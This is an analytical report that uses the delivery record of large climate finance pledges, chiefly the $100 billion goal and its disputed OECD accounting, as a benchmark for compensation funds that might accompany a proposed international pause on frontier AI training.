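# The track record of large climate finance pledges as a benchmark for AI pause funds

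## AI pause funds and the climate pledges used to judge them

An AI pause is an international agreement to temporarily halt or cap the training of the most advanced artificial intelligence models. Some states would lose income or growth under such an agreement and might ask for money before signing. A pause fund would compensate them, but none exists. If governments ever promise one, the states due to receive the money will want to know how much of it is likely to arrive. The largest body of evidence on this comes from climate finance, which is money for cutting emissions, adapting to climate change or repairing climate damage in developing countries. Developed countries (here, the states that the UN climate treaties oblige to provide this money) have made large climate finance pledges since 2009.

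### What a pause would restrict

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used to train AI models. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use when they wrote, took about four times the proposed ceiling.

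A cap on computation alone would soon lose its effect, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. So the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms and, according to MIRI's *Summary* of it, research on more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. Owners would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Existing models could keep running, and self-driving cars and other narrow uses would be exempt. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades.

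Other proposals are milder. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap but expects governments to raise it in steps, and points out that AI would keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario called "Plan A", as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China stop frontier research for a couple of years, as Semafor reported, and then resume under joint rules, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040. The economy roughly doubles every year even with the slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, discussed the scenario in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

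A state asked to give up decades of progress has a much larger claim to compensation than one asked to wait two years for a boom.

### Who could lose, and whether they would need paying

Owners of computing capacity have the most money at stake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025. It expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on such clusters in 2026, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Under a pause, the chips would keep some value because they could still run existing models, but owners who had built capacity for ever larger training runs could not use it for that purpose. The United States would probably lose the most in absolute terms, but because it would also be leading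 the agreement, it is more likely to pay compensation than to receive it.

AI chip production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Under the MIRI draft, chip plants would have to accept monitoring or shut down, and each sale of advanced chips would need approval. Taiwan and the Netherlands would lose sales they can count on today.

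Other states would mainly lose future gains. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that European and other "bridge powers" could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their computing capacity. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A pause would prevent the bridge powers from building these models. Most countries are further behind. The United States and China capture around 65 percent of investment across the AI industry, from chips to applications, according to an estimate by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain reported in Digital Watch's *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap*. Other countries would mainly give up growth they hope for, and Dennis and Manning's *Options and Motivations for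 International AI Benefit Sharing* warns that AI's benefits may not spread widely by default. Because nobody can observe growth that a pause prevented, a compensation formula would rest on a forecast, and every claimant would have a reason to forecast high.

The main reason to pay states to join a pause is that a pause with gaps does not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last until the next state caught up, likely a couple of years. A capable state outside the agreement could undo the pause, so it can ask for payment to join. If it stayed out, it would also benefit from the lower risk created by other states' restraint without restraining itself.

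Supporters of a pause tend to think this problem is small. Scher and colleagues expect the two leading powers to bring in nearly everyone else through their influence and by explaining the danger. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, calls sharing benefits with other countries a "nice gesture" that "isn't strictly necessary", since he thinks no other country can do much with AI. Friedman counters in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have leverage of their own and would bargain over security guarantees, exemptions, access to technology and industrial rents (the extra profits of a supplier that is hard to replace).

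Which side is right seems to depend on whether a state relies on others for its AI chips. The coalition could cut off a state that imports them, and the threat alone might be enough. It could not so easily cut off the states that make the chips or the machines used to produce them. Friedman has the better argument about those few suppliers, and they are rich countries with large industries to protect, so their price could be high.

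### What the proposals offer

The written proposals mostly offer benefits in kind. Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions where those incentives fail. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow only parties to the treaty to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The draft would fund its inspection agency through assessed contributions, which are payments set for each state by an agreed formula, in this case one derived from the scale the UN uses for its own budget. States could add voluntary contributions for safety research and for helping members build up their capacity. All of this money would pay for running the agency and for technical cooperation, and none of it would compensate states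 for their losses.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the incentives that researchers had proposed by then. They found joint research laboratories, the sharing of AI resources and technology with states behind the frontier, and trade rules that would shut uncertified states out of the market for AI products, but no cash fund. They cite evidence that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms, which counts in favour of the trade proposal and against relying on goodwill.

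Plan A comes closest to offering cash. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that neither side's machines survive if the deal collapses. According to a passage quoted in *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the hosts would receive "monetary payments, jobs, and a share in the new AI economy". The passage gives no sum, and the payments are closer to rent for hosting dangerous facilities than to compensation for lost growth. Other countries that follow the rules would get data centres, access to AI and a share of future AI wealth. That share is attractive if AI progress resumes within a few years, but if the halt lasts for decades there is much less to share, and cash would have to make up more of the offer.

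None of these proposals sets a total for a pause fund, lists who would pay into it, or gives a rule for measuring what a state has lost, so any estimate of what such a fund would pay out has to assume its size.

### The climate promises

Climate finance offers cases in which governments did name large sums. The main promises fit in a short timeline:

- 2009: at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. Governments later extended this $100 billion goal to 2025.
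- 2022 to 2023: governments agreed in Sharm el-Sheikh to create a fund for countries hit by climate harm, and a year later in Dubai they put it into operation. Its formal name is the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, or the loss and damage fund for short.
- 2024: in Baku, governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. This $300 billion goal is part of what negotiators call the "new collective quantified goal".

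The promises differ in form, which affects how they can be measured. The $100 billion and $300 billion goals are yearly totals that a group of countries took on jointly, without agreeing how much each would pay. The loss and damage fund collects voluntary pledges from individual governments, so an observer can track each pledge from its announcement.

### What counts as climate finance

A grant is money that the recipient keeps. A loan is money that the recipient pays back, usually with interest. Many loans to developing countries carry easier terms than a commercial bank would offer, which makes them partly a gift. The size of the gift is the loan's grant equivalent, its face value less the present value of the repayments:

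$$\text{grant equivalent} = F - \sum_t \frac{R_t}{(1+d)^t}$$

Here *F* is the amount lent, *R*ₜ is the repayment due in year *t*, and *d* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value. For example, an interest-free loan of $100 million might be due in one payment after ten years. At an assumed discount rate of 5 percent, that payment is worth about $61 million today, so the loan's grant equivalent is about $39 million. At an assumed rate of 9 percent, the same loan has a grant equivalent of about $58 million. If the loan carried interest at the discount rate, its grant equivalent would be zero.

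Public climate money moves in two main ways. Bilateral finance goes directly from one government to another country. Other money goes through multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, which many governments own and which lend to developing countries. "Provided and mobilised" finance includes this public money, whether given or lent, plus the private investment it is credited with attracting. If a development bank lends $40 million to a solar farm, private investors put in $60 million, and accountants accept that the loan attracted them, the project adds $100 million to the total, even though none of it is a grant.

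Climate finance is additional if the government would not have spent the money anyway, for example as ordinary aid. If a ministry moves $50 million from rural clinics to flood defences, climate finance rises by $50 million but total help stays the same. Measuring additionality means guessing what the ministry would otherwise have done, so careful analysts can disagree about the same budget.

### Using a past record as a benchmark

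Past climate pledges can serve as a base rate for judging AI pause funds. A forecaster finds similar promises, measures how much of each was delivered, and uses the result as a first estimate, then adjusts for differences in the new case. This relies on past results rather than on a promise's wording or the sincerity of those making it. The estimate's reliability depends on how closely the past promises resemble the new one, and here the sample is small. Largely the same group of rich governments made all three climate promises, so they don't amount to three independent trials. That is a reason to check them against funds with different contributors and rules.

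The measure is the delivery ratio, which is the money that has reached a stated stage by a stated date, divided by the money promised. A contribution to a fund passes through four stages: it is pledged when a government announces it, signed when the government puts the pledge in a contract, paid in when the fund receives it, and disbursed when the recipient receives it. If governments pledge $10 billion to a fund and, five years later, have signed contracts for $8 billion and paid in $6 billion, of which the fund has disbursed $2 billion, the delivery ratio is 0.8 for money signed, 0.6 for money paid in and 0.2 for money disbursed.

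All of those figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a delivery ratio means little without its stage and date. The paid-in ratio is the fairest test of whether donors kept their word. A state waiting for compensation would care about the disbursed ratio, which can be low because donors defaulted or because the fund is slow to approve projects. The date matters as much as the stage because donors often pay in instalments over several years, so a young fund looks worse than it may turn out to be. Similarly, a yearly goal reached two years late gives a ratio below 1 at the deadline and 1 or more two years later.

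The delivery ratio also does not reflect the type of finance provided. If governments met a goal entirely with loans at market interest, the ratio would be 1, but the grant equivalent would be zero.

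## The $100 billion goal: what was promised and what the official count shows

The $100 billion goal is the oldest of the three climate promises and the only one whose deadline has passed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics, has kept the official count since 2015. By its figures, developed countries missed the goal in 2020 and 2021, met it in 2022, and exceeded it by roughly a third in 2023 and 2024.

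### How governments settled on $100 billion

Developed countries committed to help pay for climate action in poorer ones in the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), but they set no amount for 17 years. *Rebuilding Confidence and Trust After the $100 billion* (Skounti and Erzini Vernoit, 2024), a history written for the Moroccan think tank IMAL, traces the figure to the months before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. The economist Nicholas Stern argued that year that rich countries should provide about $100 billion a year for adaptation by the early 2020s and another $100 billion for cutting emissions, all on top of existing aid. The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, wanted 1 percent of rich countries' GDP, or around $400 billion a year, which a British official called an "obviously fantasy figure".

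In June 2009 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, proposed $100 billion a year in total climate finance by 2020. Dialogue Earth's *UK proposes $100-billion climate fund* reports that he called it a "working figure" that might end a stand-off over hypothetical sums. The proposal had terms that later disappeared. Mabey (2009), in *Road to Copenhagen*, described the money as additional finance, and Brown would have let donors count no more than a tenth of their existing aid promises towards it. Brown also suggested raising some of the money through levies on international aviation and shipping. Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, then took to Copenhagen a proposal he had worked out with Stern. According to the London School of Economics (LSE), it included an intermediate step of $50 billion a year by 2015, which also disappeared later.

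Developing countries had threatened to walk out of the talks by the time Hillary Clinton, the US secretary of state, arrived on 17 December. Clinton announced that the United States would work with others towards "jointly mobilizing $100 billion a year by 2020", according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *A Naked Form of Blackmail* (2009), and said she expected the money to come from public and private sources. The Financial Express' *Hillary brightens grim mood at climate talks* reported that she made the offer conditional on a strong accord in which all major economies would cut emissions and open their results to scrutiny, a demand aimed at China, India and Brazil. She did not specify how much of the $100 billion the United States would provide.

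The chair of the African heads of state on climate change considered the figure inadequate but supported it as better than no deal. Tuvalu's chief negotiator compared the deal to thirty pieces of silver. Joe Thwaites, a climate finance specialist quoted in NRDC's *To Speed Up Climate Progress, Support for Developing Countries Is Key*, calls the number "more or less a compromise", and Carbon Brief's *How can climate finance be increased from billions to trillions?* calls it arbitrary. Both descriptions seem fair, since the sum was a quarter of what the recipients had asked for and was meant to cover both adaptation and emission cuts, although Stern had estimated that adaptation alone would need that much.

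The conference took note of the Copenhagen Accord but did not adopt it, because several countries objected to the wider deal. *Where's the Money?* (Schalatek, Bird and Brown, 2010) described the accord as a non-binding political agreement and called it uncertain whether governments would fulfil the financial promises. In 2010, governments wrote the goal into a formal UN decision, the UNFCCC's *COP16 Cancun Agreement*. In Paris in 2015, they extended it to 2025.

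### The wording as a contract

In the eighth paragraph of the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developed countries "commit to a goal of mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020, in the context of "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". Read as a contract, this sentence is clear about the amount but vague about most of the other terms.

Developed countries made the pledge jointly, and neither the Cancun nor the Paris decision set the national shares that the Accord had left out, so a government that paid very little had not broken any promise of its own. *A fair share of climate finance*, from the British think tank ODI, accepts that leaving out a formula may have been a necessary compromise in 2009, but points out that the omission makes individual countries hard to hold to account.

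The terms on what counts are very broad. The money could come from a "wide variety of sources, public and private, bilateral and multilateral". Nobody defined "mobilizing", and the wording doesn't specify whether a loan counts in full or only at its grant equivalent. The signatories promised rigorous and transparent accounting, but partly under guidelines that did not yet exist. Six years later, governments were still asking a technical committee to draw up accounting rules by November 2018, according to the decisions in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016).

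The OECD's count is about as generous to donors as the goal's vague wording allows, and it still came out below $100 billion in 2020 and 2021. A stricter count would also show a miss in both years. *Rebooting a failed promise of climate finance*, a 2021 commentary in *Nature Climate Change*, therefore goes too far for those years when it concludes that the vagueness makes it impossible to know whether developed countries delivered. Its conclusion is more persuasive from 2022 onwards, when the answer does depend on what is counted.

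The deadline is the clearest term after the amount. Yearly finance had to reach $100 billion by 2020. The Accord also promised close to $30 billion in total for 2010 to 2012, about $10 billion a year. It set no targets for the years between 2012 and 2020, so nobody could say that donors were behind schedule. Developing countries hoped for interim targets at the Doha conference in 2012 but did not get them.

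Developed countries committed to the goal in Copenhagen, but the extension in Paris was weaker, recording only that they "intend to continue" the goal through 2025. Neither text has a rule on whether a surplus in one year makes up for a shortfall in another.

It is less clear whether the $100 billion had to be new money. The paragraph opens with a promise of "new and additional" funding and repeats the phrase for the $30 billion, but not for the $100 billion. According to Skounti and Erzini Vernoit, some developed countries argue that the requirement does not cover the whole $100 billion. Even where it applies, governments never agreed on a baseline, such as the aid they gave in 2009, and each donor chose its own definition. Brown's cap of a tenth would have limited how much existing aid donors could count.

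The Accord set no penalty for missing the goal. It did not charge interest on late money, require donors to make up a shortfall or appoint an arbiter. Donors could even have used the phrase about meaningful mitigation to argue that recipients had not cut emissions enough, though no one was assigned to judge that either.

The formal consequence of missing the goal was a sentence of disapproval. At the Glasgow conference in 2021, governments noted "with deep regret" that developed countries had not met the goal, and they used the same words in Dubai in 2023 about the result for 2021. Just before Glasgow, Canada and Germany coordinated a Delivery Plan in which donors expected to pass $100 billion in 2023. More than 100 civil society organisations had asked for a promise to exceed the goal in later years so that the average would reach $100 billion a year, but the plan did not include one. Sultan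 Al Jaber, who presided over the Dubai talks, called the failure "dismal". Developed countries as a group lost trust and negotiating goodwill, including those that had contributed the most.

### How the OECD counts the money

With no agreed definition, the practical meaning of the goal came from whoever did the counting. Donor countries asked the OECD to do it. The method chapter of the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* divides the total into four components: bilateral public finance, multilateral public finance, export credits and private finance mobilised. The calculation for a given year can be written as

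$$C = B + \sum_i s_i M_i + X + P_B + \sum_i s_i P_i$$

where *B* is bilateral public finance, *M*ᵢ is the climate finance of development bank or climate fund *i*, *s*ᵢ is the share of that institution's money that the OECD attributes to developed countries, *X* is export credits, *P*_B is the private finance that bilateral money mobilised, and *P*ᵢ is the private finance that institution *i* mobilised.

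Bilateral finance is the simplest part. National aid agencies and development banks make grants and loans or buy shares in projects, and their governments report the amounts. The OECD counts loans at face value, one of the critics' main complaints.

Development banks need an extra step because developing countries own part of them. The OECD works out how much of each bank's lending to credit to developed countries, based on every member country's recent and past contributions and the bank's ability to raise further money on capital markets. The share is 71.3 percent for the World Bank's main lending arm, 61.2 percent for the African Development Bank, 28.6 percent for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and 100 percent for the European Investment Bank. In 2024 development banks provided $71.3 billion of climate finance, of which the OECD credited $50.5 billion to developed countries and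 left out the rest.

The banks raise most of the money they lend by borrowing from investors, using their members' contributions as backing. The attributed share is therefore the lending that developed countries' past and present contributions support, not the amount their treasuries paid that year.

The same step applies to multilateral climate funds, but it changes little because developed countries supply nearly all their money. The developed-country share is 99 percent for the Green Climate Fund and 100 percent for the Adaptation Fund.

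Export credits are loans, guarantees or insurance from a government agency that help a country's firms sell abroad. The OECD's count includes those related to climate, which are mostly for renewable energy. They have never been a large part of the total.

Mobilised private finance is the hardest part to measure. The OECD counts private money only when it can link that money to a particular public transaction, for example when a commercial bank joins a loan arranged by a development bank, or when an investor relies on a public guarantee. To prevent double counting, if several public bodies back the same project, each reports only its own share of the private money. The OECD does not count investment that follows from a policy change. When a development bank or climate fund mobilised the money, the OECD applies the attribution share again.

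If the World Bank's main arm lends $100 million for a wind farm and mobilises $60 million from private investors, the OECD adds 71.3 percent of both amounts, about $114 million, to the total. For the same deal, it would add about $46 million if the lender were the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and the full $160 million if the lender were the European Investment Bank.

The count excludes developing countries' spending on themselves, what they give each other, and private investment with no public involvement. These exclusions fit the goal, which concerned only what developed countries would mobilise.

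It is unclear which stage of a contribution these figures measure. The OECD began including an International Monetary Fund trust in 2022, when the trust first committed money. This suggests that the multilateral entries record commitments to projects, which are closer to "signed" than to "disbursed". A project may receive the money over several years after a bank commits it.

The results also arrive late, because under current UN reporting rules bilateral data come out three to four years after the year they describe. The OECD therefore asked donors for early figures for its 2026 report. It had no bilateral data from one provider for 2023 or 2024, so it estimated the amounts from that provider's general aid statistics and checked the estimate against official statements and earlier trends. An error in this estimate could not plausibly change the finding that the goal was met in 2024, because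 the total was $36.7 billion above the goal and bilateral finance from all providers was $43.9 billion. Figures for 2025, the last year of the goal, will not be available before 2027.

### The results from 2013 to 2024

The figures up to 2022 come from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024). Argus Media's *Rich nations beat $100bn climate finance goal in 2023-4* (2026) lists the OECD's components for 2023 and 2024. All amounts are in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

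| Year | Bilateral public | Multilateral public | Export credits | Private mobilised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 52.4 |
| 2014 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 1.6 | 16.7 | 61.8 |
| 2015 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 2.5 | n/a | n/a |
| 2016 | 28.0 | 18.9 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 58.5 |
| 2017 | 27.0 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 71.6 |
| 2018 | 32.0 | 30.5 | 2.7 | 14.7 | 79.9 |
| 2019 | 28.7 | 34.7 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 80.4 |
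| 2020 | 31.4 | 36.9 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 83.3 |
| 2021 | 34.5 | 38.7 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 89.6 |
| 2022 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 115.9 |
| 2023 | 50.2 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 22.9 | 132.8 |
| 2024 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 4.6 | 30.5 | 136.7 |

The figures in some rows add up to 0.1 more or less than the total because of rounding. The OECD changed how it measured private finance in 2015, so it has no total for that year, and its 2013 and 2014 totals are not directly comparable with later ones.

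News reports gave two totals for public climate finance in 2024. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reported $101.6 billion, while Benefits Canada, a trade magazine, reported $106.2 billion. Bilateral and multilateral finance add up to $101.6 billion. Adding $4.6 billion in export credits gives $106.2 billion, and private finance brings the total to $136.7 billion.

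The OECD's earlier report confirms this reading. Its table for 2022 gives subtotals of $91.6 billion without export credits and $94.1 billion with them, and the OECD calls the smaller one "public climate finance." By that definition, the 2024 figure is $101.6 billion. The larger 2024 figure is not wrong, since government agencies back export credits, but it should not be compared with the $91.6 billion for 2022.

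Public finance alone exceeded $100 billion in both 2023 and 2024, but not in 2022. Without private investment, the goal was therefore first met in 2023, three years late. However, the Accord allowed private sources to count, so under its terms the goal was met in 2022.

### Late, then exceeded

The delivery ratio was 0.83 in 2020 ($83.3 billion of the $100 billion goal) and 0.90 in 2021. The shortfalls in those two years, $16.7 billion and $10.4 billion, total $27.1 billion. The surpluses of the next three years total $85.4 billion.

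| Year | Delivery ratio | Running balance since 2020 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.83 | −16.7 |
| 2021 | 0.90 | −27.1 |
| 2022 | 1.16 | −11.2 |
| 2023 | 1.33 | +21.6 |
| 2024 | 1.37 | +58.3 |

Donors had made up the earlier shortfall, in cumulative terms, by the end of 2023. From 2020 to 2024 they provided and mobilised $558.3 billion against the $500 billion promised, a ratio of 1.12. The total for 2025 may well be lower, because the Trump administration cut American aid programmes that year. But the six-year average would fall below $100 billion only if the 2025 total were under $41.7 billion, less than a third of the 2024 level.

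The official figures support the donors' case well. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said in the organisation's press release that the third year above $100 billion showed "clear commitment to supporting developing economies". Donors also did better than their own plans had suggested. Before Glasgow, the OECD used the plans of governments and banks to project that the total would pass $100 billion in 2023 and might not reach the level actually recorded in 2022 until 2025.

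But developed countries had eleven years' notice and still missed the one date they had set. Averaging is also an after-the-fact interpretation that favors them. Nothing in the text provides for it, and they declined to promise it in 2021, when it would have bound them. The delay had a modest cost for recipients, at least on paper. At the 5 percent discount rate used earlier, a dollar that arrives two years late is worth about 91 cents. The uncertainty may have been worse, because a finance ministry that had planned on the money would have had to guess for years whether the goal had been met. The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries* (2022) confirmed the 2020 miss about a year and a half after that year ended, and governments did not have firm proof of the 2022 success until May 2024.

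The official record gives a ratio of delivered to promised finance of 0.83 at the deadline and 1.12 over the first five years. Both are upper estimates because they use face values and a broad definition of climate finance. Adjusting for loans, relabelled aid and inflation would lower them.

### Where the shortfall and the surplus came from

Donors delivered the public finance part of the promise on schedule. In 2016 they published a roadmap to the $100 billion, which drew on an OECD analysis of existing pledges by governments and development banks. The OECD estimated that the pledges made in 2015 alone would raise public finance from an average of $41 billion a year in 2013 and 2014 to $67 billion in 2020. The actual figure, excluding export credits, was $68.4 billion.

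Private investment fell short. With public finance at $68.4 billion and export credits at $1.9 billion, private finance would have had to reach $29.7 billion in 2020 to meet the goal. It was $13.1 billion, lower than in any of the previous three years, and did not reach the required level until 2024. Donors were still responsible for the gap, because they had promised the whole $100 billion and could have made up the difference with public money. But the public pledges with a named donor and amount came in slightly above the forecast, while private investors had pledged nothing. This suggests that specific public pledges were a better guide to what would arrive than the headline total was.

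The total rose by $26.3 billion in 2022, the largest annual increase on record. Development banks contributed the most, with a $12.6 billion increase in their attributed finance. Most of that increase came from larger projects, since the number of activities that multilateral institutions reported barely changed. Private finance added $7.5 billion after several flat years, and bilateral finance added $6.5 billion. Finance from the multilateral climate funds fell.

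Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups on debt and development, attributes the later surplus to development banks and private investment rather than bilateral public money in *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*. This is wrong for 2023, when bilateral finance rose by $9.2 billion, more than half of the total increase. In 2024, however, bilateral finance fell by $6.3 billion, while private finance rose by a third, to $30.5 billion. Raphael Jachnik, who led the OECD's report, told the news agency AFP that the fall in bilateral finance partly reflected a return to normal after an unusual year. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* puts the private money that development banks mobilised at $17.4 billion in 2024, up from $14.3 billion the year before.

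Eurodad's reading fits the figures better over the whole period. Between 2020 and 2024 the yearly total grew by $53.4 billion. Multilateral public finance contributed $20.8 billion of that, private finance $17.4 billion, bilateral public finance $12.5 billion and export credits $2.7 billion. Most of the growth in private finance also came through multilateral institutions, which mobilised $8 billion in 2020 and $21.9 billion in 2024. Development banks and climate funds, including the private money they mobilised, account for about 65 percent of the rise. Bilateral public finance, which donor governments control most directly, accounts for less than a quarter.

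This was partly deliberate. After Glasgow, developed countries pressed the development banks to lend more for climate projects, and John Kerry, the US climate envoy, insisted that the banks do so without new money from donors.

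## Why critics say the $100 billion goal was not met

Many developing countries and campaign groups reject the OECD's finding that donors met the $100 billion goal in 2022. They object to what the total includes and to donors having chosen who would calculate it, though few dispute the arithmetic. For example, the total rises when a development bank lends more, even if its member governments have given it no new money.

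### Loans at face value

Recipients have to pay back most public climate finance. In 2024, loans came to $68.5 billion, or 67 percent of the public total, and grants to $29.7 billion, according to Down To Earth. Grants were therefore about 22 percent of the headline figure of $136.7 billion. Teresa Anderson of the charity ActionAid noted the grant total and complained of "smoke and mirrors" in Climate Action Network's collection of reactions, *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026).

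The mix of loans and grants depends on who provides the money and who receives it. According to the OECD, loans made up close to 90 percent of development bank finance between 2016 and 2022, compared with 57 percent of bilateral finance and 39 percent of the money from multilateral climate funds. Grants made up 64 percent of public climate finance for low-income countries over those years, but only 13 percent for lower-middle-income countries such as India and Bangladesh.

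The official count records loans at face value, whatever their grant equivalent. Suppose a government lends $100 million to a lower-middle-income country for 20 years at 2 percent interest. The borrower pays only interest for the first five years and then repays the principal in 15 equal yearly instalments. It pays back $126 million in all, but much of that comes late, so its present value is lower:

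| Discount rate | Present value of repayments ($ million) | Grant equivalent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 80.5 | 19.5 |
| 7 percent | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| 9 percent | 49.4 | 50.6 |

The OECD's rules for ordinary aid set the discount rate at 6, 7 or 9 percent, with the highest rate for the poorest borrowers. Under these rules, the gift in this loan would be worth $40.5 million. Critics think these rates are too high. A government that can borrow at 3 percent, and expects defaults to cost it another 1 percent a year, gives up only about $19.5 million on the same loan.

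If the interest rate is 5 percent instead of 2, the lender comes out about $10 million ahead at the 4 percent discount rate. At the OECD's 7 percent discount rate, the same loan still appears to contain a gift of $16 million, or 16 percent of the loan. That is just above the OECD's 15 percent threshold for this group of countries, so the loan qualifies as concessional, meaning on easier terms than the market offers. The count for the $100 billion goal records $100 million in every case.

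Oxfam, an international charity, has published the best-known recount. The latest edition, *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), starts from the OECD's database of climate-related projects and keeps only the share that developed countries paid for. It reduces the amounts for bilateral projects in which climate is one of several aims. It counts grants in full and loans at their grant equivalent, using a discount rate based on what each lender pays to borrow, plus a margin of up to 3 percentage points for the risk of default. Private investment, export credits, guarantees and shares in companies count as zero, because the donor expects to get its money back or never spent any.

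The result for 2024 is $32.5 billion to $44.5 billion, at most a third of the official total. Oxfam's breakdown, in billions of dollars, shows where the rest went:

| Channel in 2024 | Official count | Oxfam's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral public finance | 43.9 | 18.9–28.0 |
| Development banks | 50.5 | 9.9–11.3 |
| Climate funds and other multilateral bodies | 7.2 | 4.0–5.4 |
| Export credits | 4.6 | 0 |
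| Private finance mobilised | 30.5 | 0 |
| Total | 136.7 | 32.7–44.7 |

More than a third of the gap comes from counting private finance and export credits as zero. The development banks account for another $39 billion to $41 billion. They lend on very different terms. Kowalzig and colleagues estimate that the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries gives away 56 to 74 percent of the value of its concessional loans, while the World Bank's main lending arm can expect a small profit on the loans it made in 2024, after borrowing costs and likely defaults.

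The choice of discount rate is much debated, and it matters for some lenders. In 2023, Japan's concessional climate loans were 70 percent grant by the OECD's method and 39 percent by Oxfam's. But when Oxfam reran its calculation for 2024 with OECD-style discount rates, the total rose only to between $36.6 billion and $49.3 billion. If loans count at their grant equivalent and private investment is excluded, the total is far below $100 billion with either set of rates.

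Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), written with the aid charity CARE, gives Oxfam's earlier estimate for 2022 as $28 billion to $35 billion. The rise since then is hard to interpret because Oxfam changed how it treats development bank loans and market interest rates went up. Higher market rates make a cheap loan more expensive for the lender, which increases the loan's grant equivalent. Part of the apparent growth in generosity may therefore be due to higher interest rates.

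In the same report, Oxfam and CARE recorded $62.1 billion of climate loans for 2022 and estimated that borrowers will repay $79.8 billion to $88.4 billion over the life of those loans. The grant equivalent is a better guide than this repayment total, which adds up payments over decades without discounting them. Without discounting, even the soft 2 percent loan above costs the borrower $26 million more than it received.

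In its 2026 report, the OECD defends its method as consistent with the rules governments agreed under the Paris Agreement for reporting sources and types of finance. Those rules invite donors to report grant equivalents but don't require it. Oxfam attributes the lack of a requirement to heavy resistance from developed countries, so the rules are weaker evidence that all sides accepted the method than they might seem. The OECD also points out that grants grew by 109 percent between 2016 and 2022, while loans grew by 91 percent.

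A better reply, which Oxfam partly concedes, is that its estimate measures the donor's effort rather than the recipient's benefit. If a country would have to pay 9 percent on the commercial market, the same 20-year loan at 4 percent saves it about $36 million in present value, while a lender whose borrowing cost is 4 percent gives up nothing. Counting such loans as zero correctly measures what rich countries sacrificed but understates what borrowers gained. The Copenhagen Accord was also a promise to mobilise money, and Kowalzig and colleagues say that their results do not make the official figures wrong.

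Oxfam's objection about incentives is harder to answer. A loan made at a profit counts as much toward the $100 billion as a grant of the same size, so a finance ministry under pressure to reach a target will prefer the loan. The largest bilateral lenders appear to have responded to this incentive. Oxfam and CARE found that in 2021 and 2022 France gave 5 percent of its bilateral climate finance as grants and Japan 13 percent, while Denmark and the Netherlands gave all of theirs as grants.

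### Which projects count as climate projects

Donors report most bilateral projects to the OECD with a tag called a Rio marker. An official scores each project twice, once for cutting emissions and once for adaptation. The score is 2 if that goal is a principal aim of the project, 1 if it is a significant but secondary aim, and 0 if it is not an aim. A solar farm would score 2 for cutting emissions. A rural road with better drainage against floods might score 1 for adaptation.

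The score does not show how much of the money serves the climate aim, so many donors multiply the project's cost by a fixed percentage when they report to the UN. For projects that score 1, the percentage ranges from 30 (Canada and New Zealand) to 100. If the road costs $10 million, Canada would report $3 million as climate finance and another donor could report the full $10 million. Donors differ less over projects that score 2, for which the lowest percentage is Switzerland's 85. Development banks estimate the climate part of each project themselves instead of using the markers.

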